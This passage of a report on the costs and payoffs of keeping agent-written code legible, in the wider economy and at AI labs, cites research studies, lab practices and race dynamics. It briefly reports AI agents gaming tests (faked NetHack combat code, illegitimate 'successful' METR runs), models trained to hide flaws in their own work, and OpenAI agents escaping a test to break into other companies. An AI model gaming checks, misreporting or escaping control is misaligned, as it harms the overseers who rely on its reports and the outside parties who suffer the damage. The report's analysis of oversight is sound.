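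Other students used the same tools to reduce their comprehension debt, by asking for explanations or rewriting generated code until they understood it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) therefore rejects the amount of AI use as a measure of that debt. Someone who delegates a lot may check all of it carefully, and a team can be at serious risk if nobody understands one critical component. The diaries didn't count toward grades, which probably made students more candid, but they could report only the gaps they had noticed.

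Storey describes a student team in a course on starting a business. By the eighth week, the team's simplest changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

Professionals take on this debt knowingly. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but may now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" on reading them. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but saw no choice but to keep going. Interviewees also complained that reviewers now had to do the author's checking, which is a split incentive within a single code change. Teams face the same pressure as in the capability trap, but they can now add code they don't understand at a much faster rate.

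Lyu and colleagues found two main responses. Some developers handed maintenance back to AI by giving the agent the bug, asking it for a repair and running the tests. Others proposed keeping the specifications and tests but regenerating the code when needed. In the survey, 53.9 percent rated the first approach effective, the lowest figure among the 12 practices studied, and 67.1 percent rated the second effective. The highest rating, 83.8 percent, went to writing down recurring pitfalls, constraints and conventions as instructions for agents. These teams evidently will put effort into legibility when the reader is an agent they use every day.

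The interviewees build agents for a living and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies, so they probably adopted these habits earlier than most programmers and may be more optimistic about them.

### Who understands the code now?

The studies of turnover described earlier mostly inferred who knew a file from who had written it. One common measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI has made all such measures invalid. Writing a module used to force its author to understand it, at least for a while. When an agent writes the module and a person merges it, the project's records still name an author, but that person may understand all of the code or none of it. Wheeler thinks giving more weight to carefully reviewed changes wouldn't help, because the records contain no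 evidence of understanding.

This is one independent researcher's argument, with no new data, but Wheeler proposes a way to test it. If the argument is right, AI-heavy systems with a high truck factor will take longer to recover from unfamiliar failures when their teams score low on measures of understanding, and the truck factor won't predict which systems those are. Nobody can run the test yet, because there is no good way to measure what a whole team understands.

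The argument probably goes too far for code that people work through with a model. Oertel's participants understood their generated code only somewhat less well than their own, so authorship was still some evidence of understanding. The argument is much stronger when a developer merges 20,000 lines without reading them. A manager can't tell from the records which of these happened, so the company may not know which modules nobody understands any more, or nobody ever did.

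### What agent-written code leaves behind

Agents' code seems to last about as long as human code, according to the comparisons described earlier, so making it legible can still pay off. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined whether its faults last too. They collected 302,600 code changes explicitly marked as AI-authored from 6,299 public repositories and ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change. About 9 percent of the changes introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366 problems. Of these, 89 percent were code smells, and the rest were errors or security weaknesses.

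The researchers then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each repository.

| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Overall, 22.7 percent of the problems remained. The share hardly depends on age, which suggests that most problems disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay. That fits the case for waiting to see which code lasts before tidying it. But a problem also counted as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the file, so the figures don't show how many problems people fixed deliberately.

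Liu and colleagues found that AI changes removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), which supports the idea that surface tidying now takes little effort. The changes also added more errors and security weaknesses than they removed. The study had no comparable sample of human code, so these figures can't show that AI code is worse than human code. About one in seven of the problems the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

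In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents redo repairs that people made to open-source projects before 2021, and then compare how technical debt grows from release to release with agent and human repairs. They expect it to grow faster with agents, but so far they have published only the study design. Because their method adds up the differences one repair at a time, it won't capture what happens when an agent has to build on code that an agent wrote.

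### Legible to people or legible to models

The savings from legibility depend on who maintains the code, so it increasingly matters whether that is a person or an AI agent. So far this report has discussed human legibility. Machine legibility is how easily a model can understand and correctly change a system it did not write.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built clean and messy versions of six programs. The two versions of each program behaved identically, but the messy one had many more faults, such as duplicated logic and overlong functions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version and succeeded equally often on clean and messy code. On clean code it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited.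 Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the checker they used to define clean code and would have hoped to see more success on clean code.

Saving 7 or 8 percent of tokens is a weak reason to tidy code by hand. If an agent's work on the 40-hour module costs $100 a month, clean code saves about $270 over 36 months, while 40 hours of a programmer's time costs thousands of dollars. The saving might still justify having an agent do the tidying.

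Weaker models benefit more from clean code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to restructure 5,000 short Python programs and tested whether the programs still worked. Five medium-sized models broke programs that CodeScene scores as healthy 15 to 30 percent less often than unhealthy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, broke about 13 percent of the healthy programs and 16 percent of the unhealthy ones, and Claude Code broke about 5 percent of both. The differences for these two were not statistically significant, but the researchers tested them on only 1,000 programs. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene.

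Agents have trouble with some code that looks fine by human standards. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects and had agents write them again. They kept only replacements that passed the same tests as the human originals, then gave an agent a further task on each version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set, agents solved fewer of the later tasks when building on agent code than on human code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the gap. The clearest warning sign in the code was a small change in how it checked inputs or handled errors, such as returning a default value where the human version would have stopped with an error. Patel and colleagues didn't test human maintainers, and the models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are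 no longer the best available.

The problem may grow when agents keep extending their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested this and found that agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-maintained Python repositories, and its structure was twice as eroded. Better instructions made the agents' initial code cleaner but didn't stop it from getting worse as they extended it.

The biggest obstacle to people understanding agents' code may be the amount of it. *Hunting Zombies* (2026), a post on David Bau's blog, describes a contest in which agents rewrite NetHack, a dungeon game with 442,901 lines of code, in another programming language. They are scored on whether their version draws the same screens as the original in 88 recorded games, half of them secret. One agent wrote about 130,000 lines in five weeks and scored nearly perfectly on the public games, but did far worse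 on the secret ones. In one public game, a pony kills a zombie. The agent's code for this fight rolled the dice, ignored the results and deleted the zombie. This code was easy to read line by line, but the whole program was too long for anyone to read.

Another contestant built a tool that compared hidden facts, such as each monster's health, with the original game after every keystroke. This agent scored lower on the public games but kept much more of its performance on the secret ones. Two contestants are weak evidence, but their results suggest that people can partly replace reading code with measuring what it does. Someone who knows the system still has to decide what to measure, and that takes time too.

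Recorded reasons are therefore the kind of legibility most useful to both people and models, because a model can't work out the reasons from the code any better than a person can. Storey similarly argues that both people and agents need goals and constraints, which are hard to recover later. Clear structure helps people a lot but strong models only a little, and keeping the code small enough to read mainly helps people.

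### Nearly free or nearly worthless?

These changes support two opposite predictions. The first is that organizations will stop underinvesting in legibility because it will take people almost no time, with agents writing the names, tests and guides. The second is that legibility will become nearly worthless to the organization that invests in it, because agents will also do the maintenance and few human hours will be left to save. The table applies both predictions to the module, where legibility saves 108 hours if people do all the maintenance. It counts only human hours, without discounting.

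| Human hours spent on legibility | People do all the maintenance | People do half | People do a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, by hand | 68 | 14 | −29 |
| 8, to check an agent's draft | 100 | 46 | 3 |
| 1, for a quick look | 107 | 53 | 10 |

If both predictions come true, the payoff is still positive but hardly worth anyone's attention. The table also assumes that a quick look does as much good as a careful check, which is unlikely.

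It also leaves out the occasions when an agent fails and a person has to take over. Suppose agents do all the routine maintenance, but a fault they can't fix would leave a person needing 60 extra hours to understand unreadable code. Eight hours of checking are then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault over the module's life is above about 13 percent. Legibility would work like insurance, which is easy to skip because in most years no such fault would occur.

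The regeneration approach would make code disposable, so only the specifications and tests would need to stay legible. However, in Patel and colleagues' results, the human and agent versions passed the same tests but behaved differently in ways that later caused failures. A team that regenerates a module from its tests may similarly lose behavior that other parts of the program rely on but nobody wrote down.

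So far, the evidence supports part of each prediction. Drafting and surface tidying have become very easy, but understanding has not, and the backlog of unread changes suggests that many teams are putting less effort into it. Clean structure already matters little to strong agents. But few of the people who build agents seem ready to rely on them for all maintenance, since only about half rated handing maintenance back to AI as effective.

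Better models could change this well within the module's 36 months. Borg and colleagues found that clean code clearly helped medium-sized models from 2025, but the benefit was already too small to detect in the best model they tested. If people's share of the maintenance halves every year, the savings shrink as they would under a discount rate of 100 percent a year. At that rate, 40 hours of work on the module nets only 4 hours, as the earlier table of discount rates shows. A company that expects agents to take over this quickly has a reasonable case for no longer tidying code by hand, which it did not have at ordinary discount rates.

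The same expectation is a poor reason to skip the 8-hour check, which would still save about 36 hours net. It is an even worse reason to skip the ten-minute note, because a future model may be able to work out everything the code does but can't recover a reason that was never in the code.

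## Would a positive lifetime payoff be enough for an AI lab automating its research?

AI labs have more reason than most companies to expect agents to take over maintenance, because they build the models that agents run on. They also use agents heavily in their own research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using about three days of agent work for every day of human work. A lab working this way can easily produce more code than its staff can read, and may replace much of it within months.

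### A system that lasts six months

Suppose a lab replaces the system containing the 40-hour module after 6 months instead of 36. Legibility then saves 18 hours, for a net loss of 22 hours. If an agent drafts the names, structure and explanation, and a researcher needs 5 hours to check the result, the lab has a net gain of 13 hours. The 5 hours are a guess, like the 8 in the earlier example. The table shows the net hours for several lifetimes, without discounting.

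| Months in use | Hours saved | 40 hours by hand | 8 hours of checking | 5 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | −31 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | −22 | 10 | 13 |
| 12 | 36 | −4 | 28 | 31 |
| 36 | 108 | 68 | 100 | 103 |

The gain from checking is small if agents also do most of the maintenance. If people do only a quarter of it, a 5-hour check on the 6-month system saves them 4.5 hours, a net loss of half an hour.

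The six-month figure is an assumption, since the open-source projects used to estimate the risk of scrapping were very different from a lab's experiments. It is also a poor guide to how long the code that runs training or scores models will last, because that code may serve several generations of models. A mistake in it can affect every experiment that uses it.

Programs' lifetimes may get even shorter as agents make it cheaper to rebuild them. In his newsletter *Import AI 466*, Anthropic co-founder Clark describes MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't see. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR, the research organizations that designed the test, estimate that the task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. If a lab can replace a program for $251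 and can tell whether the replacement works, it has little reason to have a researcher spend a week making the original readable.

### What an hour of delay costs

The leading labs are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a lab with a three-month lead, six weeks is almost half of that lead.

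It may seem that a lab in this position should skip anything that takes time. But an hour saved next month also helps in the race. If the race makes every hour ten times as valuable, the 5 hours of checking cost ten times as much and the 18 hours they save are worth ten times as much, so the check is still worthwhile. The race changes the answer only if an hour now is worth more than an hour later. If it is worth λ times as much, the payoff becomes

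$$P_{\text{race}} = S - \lambda C$$

where *S* is the total saving and *C* is the legibility cost. The 5-hour check on the 6-month system pays off until λ reaches 3.6. The 40 hours of work on a module that lasts 36 months pay off until λ reaches 2.7.

In the week before a major training run, λ could easily be higher than that, and postponing the check would make sense. λ should fall after the run, but if a lab is always preparing its next run, λ may never fall far enough to justify doing the check.

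Checking code takes much more staff time if other people have to wait for it. If 20 researchers can do nothing until one person has checked a module, a 5-hour check uses 100 hours of staff time, and expensive computers may be idle too. The 18 hours it saves are spread over six months and may not get the next model finished any sooner. A lab can avoid the wait by checking code during the run, but then it can't catch an error before the run starts.

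Competition therefore does the most harm to legibility work whose benefits come slowly. Suppose such work slows a lab by 10 percent and brings no benefit until much later. The lab loses about 2.6 weeks in each six-month generation of models, and a rival that skips the work would erase a three-month lead in five generations. Work that saves at least as much time as it takes within the same generation doesn't slow the lab overall.

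### Why a lab might invest anyway

The people in charge of AI labs often know the technical work well. Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* spending a night at the office in 2023 thinking about early results from research on reasoning models. A manager with that background already knows what confusing code does to an experiment, so developers don't have to explain it as they do elsewhere. But a chief scientist still can't read everything that thousands of agents write.

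A lab also usually employs both the author and the maintainer, so it benefits from the hours that legible code saves, whereas a contractor saves those hours for a client. But within a lab, the team that would have to write an explanation may not be the team that needs it. Researchers who train a model may understand their own code well enough without the explanation that a safety team needs to judge their results.

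Failed training runs give labs a stronger reason to keep their code legible. Pachocki writes that large runs are basically experiments, whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI and become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Researchers have to work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, which is much harder if nobody understands the code.

Suppose a failed run costs a lab the equivalent of 10,000 researcher hours. The 40 hours of legibility work on the 6-month system otherwise lose a net 22 hours, so they break even if they reduce the chance of a failed run by 0.22 percentage points, or about 1 in 450. The race strengthens this reason for legibility, because a failed run also delays the lab by weeks. But it applies only to code that a run depends on, which excludes most experimental scripts.

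Wrong results can also do damage long after the lab has deleted the code that produced them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud and helped establish a theory that guided the field for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. AI research moves much faster, so a bad result could affect many later experiments within months.

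For research code, then, the lifetime that matters is often the lifetime of the finding. Suppose a script lasts six weeks, but its result persuades the lab to run ten more experiments that take 40 hours each. If the result is wrong, the lab loses 400 hours. A 5-hour check that saves no maintenance is still worthwhile if it has more than a 1.25 percent chance of preventing that loss. But a lab that never discovers the mistake won't know how much time it lost by skipping the check.

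### Can tests and automated review replace understanding?

Some programmers think that people no longer need to read the code. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a security-critical program that analyzes computer commands, and doesn't read its code. When the program fails, Stannard can find new patterns of failure in a day or two of work with agents, then feeds them into the process that produces the next version. Stannard doesn't know the command languages well enough to model them fully and says the project wouldn't exist if it required reading the code.

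That benefit is a reason not to read everything. The method works for ShellSyntaxTree because its failures show up and someone can recognize them. MirrorCode has the same advantage, since the original program supplies the right answers.

The case against using this method for AI research is that experiments often have no such answers. A computer can check a formal proof or an entry in a programming competition, but nobody can list in advance everything the code for an experiment must get right. The researcher may not have thought about how to treat rare categories in the data, or what to do if a calculation becomes unstable. The agent has to settle these questions as it writes the code, and a person who doesn't understand the code can't tell whether it settled them as the researcher would have wanted.

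Running the code and correcting what looks wrong in the results won't find all of these errors. The team will miss any error that doesn't affect the things it watches, such as test failures, scores and a reviewing model's ratings. If agents keep trying until the numbers look good, some attempts will succeed because of a flaw in the measurement.

Researchers also tend to investigate disappointing results more thoroughly than pleasing ones. A bug that makes a bad method look good is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than one that makes a good method look bad, at least if people had hopes for the good method.

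Suppose a lab is testing ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and scores each method by how much of the strong model's ability it brings out. A bug in the scoring code favors some methods over others. The automated tests pass because they check only that data moves through the program correctly. The lab adopts a method that works poorly and drops a better one, and the next round of experiments may not reveal the mistake because it uses the same scoring code.

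In most fields, later work exposes errors like this. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues more generally that people can probably fix problems, or at least avoid making them worse, as long as they can see them. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, a false result could lead a lab to release a dangerous model, and people might discover the error only through the harm the model did. By this argument, experts should read the code that matters most, and labs should measure whether their teams understand it. Understanding the code would give researchers better grounds for trusting the experiments they use to judge a model, though it would not prove the model safe, since a model's behavior comes from its training.

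Some evidence suggests that automatic checks miss a lot. METR reports that, on tasks lasting more than eight hours, review showed that at least 16 percent of agents' apparently successful runs were illegitimate. The SpecBench test compares coding agents' success on checks they can see with their success on hidden ones. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the code. Most of the failures came from unusual cases and from features that didn't work together, so tests can mislead people even when an agent isn't cheating.

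These results show that a second check finds errors the first score missed, but not that a person has to do the check by reading code. Better hidden tests might catch many of the same errors. Newer models also generally cheat less than older ones on the same test, although labs give them harder tasks.

People can misjudge their own understanding too. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who didn't understand a program used to fail when they tried to change it. With AI, a change can pass every test while its reviewer wrongly believes they understand it. This weakens the case for relying on either tests or a reviewer's signature. A lab could ask reviewers to predict what the code will do in a case they haven't seen, then run the code to check.

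Tests and automated review are probably enough for much of a lab's engineering, and for results that a computer can prove, but open-ended research is harder to check this way. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 tackled the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the human authors graded its work as if reviewing for a conference. The model solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both of its papers, partly for "impenetrable prose". Two papers are a small sample and the model is no longer new, but in this experiment the work that was hardest to check automatically was also hard for experts to read.

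### Training rewards solutions that work

Labs could try to solve the problem by training models to write legible code. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever earned a reward. Passing a test works well as a reward because a computer can check it in seconds, but judging readability takes a reader. If a person spent half an hour on each of 100,000 attempts, the reading would take 50,000 hours.

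This is the same problem as paying programmers a bonus for features but not for legibility, and it may be worse for models. A salaried programmer can take pride in clear names even without a bonus for them. Models learn some good habits from human code, and agents remove a lot of surface clutter. But reinforcement learning does little to teach them to keep a program small or explain it to a newcomer if neither affects the score. Pachocki acknowledges the more general problem that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

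A lab could use another model as the reader, which would be much cheaper. But strong agents succeed about equally often on clean and messy code, so a model's ability to follow code is a poor guide to whether a person can. The trained model may also learn to produce explanations that the judge rates highly. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work". An explanation that leaves out the code's weak points may be useless to a maintainer even if it reads well.

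Customers provide some pressure in the other direction. Transformer notes that businesses want accurate models that don't flatter their users, which also helps safety. They may want readable code if their own staff have to maintain it. A business that leaves maintenance to agents has less reason to pay for readable code.

### Three different payoffs

So far the question has been whether legibility pays off for the lab over a system's lifetime. Competition changes that payoff, because an hour now is worth more than an hour later. The payoff to the public is different again, because it includes everyone else's gains and losses as well as the lab's. Much of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people outside the lab, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into at least two other companies.

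The following numbers are invented. A lab can spend 5 hours checking the 6-month module, which saves 18 hours of maintenance. Or it can spend 40 hours making sure that a person thoroughly understands the code, which saves the same 18 hours and also reduces the chance of a serious accident by 1 in 10,000. The harm from the accident would be equivalent to losing 200,000 hours of work for the lab and 1,000,000 for everyone else, so the reduction is worth 20 hours to the lab and 100 to others. In the race, an hour now counts as much as two hours later.

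| Choice | Payoff to the lab | Payoff under competition | Payoff to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for 5 hours | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Understand thoroughly, 40 hours | −2 | −42 | 98 |

The payoff from the 5-hour check is positive in every column, so a well-run lab would do it even in a race. It would then stop, because the next 35 hours of work are worth only 20 hours to the lab, though they are worth 120 to the public. A positive payoff to the lab is therefore enough to get some legibility, but the lab chooses how much based on its own costs and risks.

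The public column leaves out the lead that a careful lab loses, because that loss is mostly its rivals' gain. Delay would still do the public some harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a long delay would hurt people who are ill now. He also worries about authoritarian governments getting ahead. These harms would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit in the example, but the example's accident is also invented, and a lower chance of it would change the answer.

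Even two labs that cared only about themselves could do better by agreeing to be careful. Suppose a rival lab loses 200,000 of the hours that outsiders lose to an accident, perhaps because the accident leads to emergency rules for the whole industry. Each lab loses 15 hours by doing the thorough work rather than the short check, and gains 20 if the other lab does it, so each is 5 hours better off if both do it. But each lab is better off skipping it, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the whole question of slowing down. The race between labs makes skipping the work more tempting, because a lab that is careful alone also falls behind.

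Legal liability could close part of the gap between lab and public. A lab that had to pay for all the harm in the example would choose the thorough work, because its payoff would be 98 rather than 13. In practice, a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and victims would have trouble proving that code nobody had read caused the accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but not enough on its own, and Amodei also wants regulation alongside it.

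Labs can compete over safety as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Legibility could spread this way if good researchers preferred labs where they could understand the code. But recruits can't easily see how legible a lab's code is before they join. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI.

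Labs may not even make the investments that would pay off for them. The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that labs are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety work, and that doing more would serve each lab's own interest by increasing sales. This is one commentator's judgment, and he doesn't estimate the returns. But labs plausibly underinvest in legibility too, since their managers face the same deadlines and have the same trouble seeing its benefits as managers elsewhere.

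### Can one lab slow down alone?

If the public needs more legibility than is in a lab's interest to provide, somebody has to accept a slower pace. Many people at the labs doubt that one company can do so alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said their companies could be close to automating AI research, which might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

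The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. One count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. But several of them set their companies' research plans, and they know firsthand the pressure they describe.

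In an essay published in September, Pachocki writes that he expects AI systems to do more and more of their own development, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he believes broader measures are necessary. He wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the standards exist.

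He also gives the main reason for not slowing down, which is that defending against dangerous AI requires powerful AI. Kahn calls this argument circular. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on automating AI development because it believes that is the only way to remain at the frontier, even though he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively. He comes close to admitting that the company's payoff differs from the public's.

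Some labs have slowed down on their own since then, or say they have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No specific incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, so it accepted the delay despite the pressure that listed companies face. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would stay private for the rest of the year because it could do its safety work better that way, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

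A lab with 1,000 researchers has 240,000 working hours in six weeks, enough to spend 40 hours making each of 6,000 modules more legible if its researchers did nothing else. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and neither requires people to understand the rest of its code.

These delays count against the strongest reading of the July statement because they show that a lab can slow down alone for weeks, though not that it could do so for a year. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid to shape regulation in their own favor. That motive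 could explain some of the public statements, but it poorly explains a delay that gives rivals six weeks.

A lab that promises to hold back when necessary has to know when that is. One of OpenAI's main tools is reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer, and Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence labs have in their monitoring. If a lab refused to train a stronger model until its people understood the current one, legibility would help it move faster, and much of the conflict between its payoff and the public's would disappear. But a lab that can waive this rule when a rival gets close still has an incentive to skip legibility work.

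## What have AI labs done when legibility had a cost?

A lab can skip legibility work without outsiders noticing, but the leading labs have published a good deal about how they work. Their accounts cover whether people can understand the code that agents write for the lab and whether people can follow a model's chain of thought.

### How much is there to read?

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent running time each) for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's working hours. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If checking a day of agent work took a person one hour, checking all of it would take an average of 3.1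 hours of each researcher's eight-hour day.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but people lose a chance to learn how each other's systems work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described such requests for help as creating "a little debt, a little mutual awareness".

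People still steer the longer tasks. OpenAI used a model to judge how its researchers' requests turned out. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so somebody was following the work closely enough to correct it. But an intervention may be a one-line instruction, and OpenAI doesn't report how much of the agents' code people read or give a rule for when they must read it.

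Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fairly good measure of how much there is to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need the whole working day to read the same share.

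### Anthropic's steps away from reading code

The team that makes Claude Code has published the most about giving up this reading of code. InfoQ (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its team, described giving Claude ways to test its own changes, so that the code was already in good shape by the time an engineer read it. In June, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Cherny had not written code by hand for eight months. He said that Claude Code now wrote, reviewed and security-checked its own code, and that the speed was worrying.

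On July 17, Cherny posted a list of steps by which engineering teams adopt AI. The table follows the paraphrase in the blog post *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* by rentierdigital.

| Step | What people do |
|---|---|
| 0, gated | Keep AI away from anything important |
| 1, assisted | Work beside one agent and make every decision |
| 2, parallel | Direct about 5 to 10 agents, each on its own copy of the code |
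| 3, supervised autonomy | Handle exceptions while agents review each other's work and merge routine changes |
| 4, AI-native | Set goals for 1,000 or more agents and judge the outcomes without reading the changes |

Cherny wrote that at step 3, people stop checking whether someone read the code and instead ask what information the model lacked, so that they can supply it in future. Cherny put Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4" and claimed to have personally reached step 4. Cherny advised other teams to build up trust in automatic checks before moving to the next step.

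Step 3 preserves some legibility, since supplying missing context means writing down constraints and reasons, which help people too. The lab has a strong incentive to do it, because agents read these notes every day and the savings arrive within hours. But people ask what context was missing only after they notice that something went wrong. The rentierdigital post describes an agent that finished a task efficiently by connecting website accounts that had to stay separate. Nobody had written that rule down because it seemed too obvious. The code worked, and a person at step 4 wouldn't have read the change.

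### What the team still wants people to review

The closest thing to a published rule on what people should review comes from Fiona Fung, the director of engineering for Claude Code, in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026). Humans were once expected to review everything. Now Claude checks style, finds bugs and adds tests, while people review what needs their expertise. Fung wants lawyers to judge legal risk, specialists to review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system, and product managers and designers to judge whether a feature is any good. Fung expects this division to change with each new model.

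Two other norms affect legibility more directly. Engineers with a question about the code now ask Claude before they ask the person who made the change. Claude can explain what the code does, but not reasons that nobody recorded. The team has also moved from design documents to discussions attached to code changes, or to prototypes. A discussion leaves a record next to the code it explains, which may be better than a document nobody updates, but a prototype leaves no explanation.

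Fung recommends tracking how long new staff take to become effective, how long changes take to merge, and how many changes Claude assisted. The time new staff take to become effective could be a rough measure of legibility, since newcomers need it most. On Fung's team, new engineers ship real code within their first week. But a newcomer with an agent can ship code without understanding the system around it, so a fast start is now weak evidence of legibility.

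The Claude Code team has a reasonable case for its approach. Its product changes so quickly that a six-month plan was out of date by month three, and explaining code that will soon be replaced saves little time. In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, about 90 percent of which Claude writes. Nobody has a complete model of most large programs either, but each part used to have an author who understood it.

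The team uses a lot of automatic checking in place of human reading. One code change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and most of an automatic reviewer's work was on code that predated the change. The team also acknowledged that it lacked a control it wanted. By November, InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) described several layers of automatic checks and AI review, with human approval depending on the risk. The aim was to reduce manual review without causing more faults in service.

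Anthropic's main evidence for automatic review comes from looking back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. An automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. This shows that the tool is useful, but it isn't an even comparison with human reviewers, because the sample contains only bugs that people had missed and leaves out any that people caught and Claude would have missed.

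Anthropic still defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. But the company has much better evidence that its code works than that engineers can understand it. A model grades whether each session succeeded, and on the most open-ended problems the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. To judge whether code is understandable, Anthropic relies on staff opinion, which is divided. Many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

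The labs have mostly worked on making code legible where this takes little staff time or brings quick benefits. Anthropic's staff have used Claude for cleanup they had long put off, and automatic review takes computing time but few working hours. Expert attention is scarcer, and the Claude Code team now reserves it for high-risk changes. Judged by its benefits over the product's lifetime, this is roughly the right policy for a product that changes every few months. It would be riskier for the code that trains and scores models, and neither company has published a comparable rule for that code.

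### Why readable reasoning may become expensive

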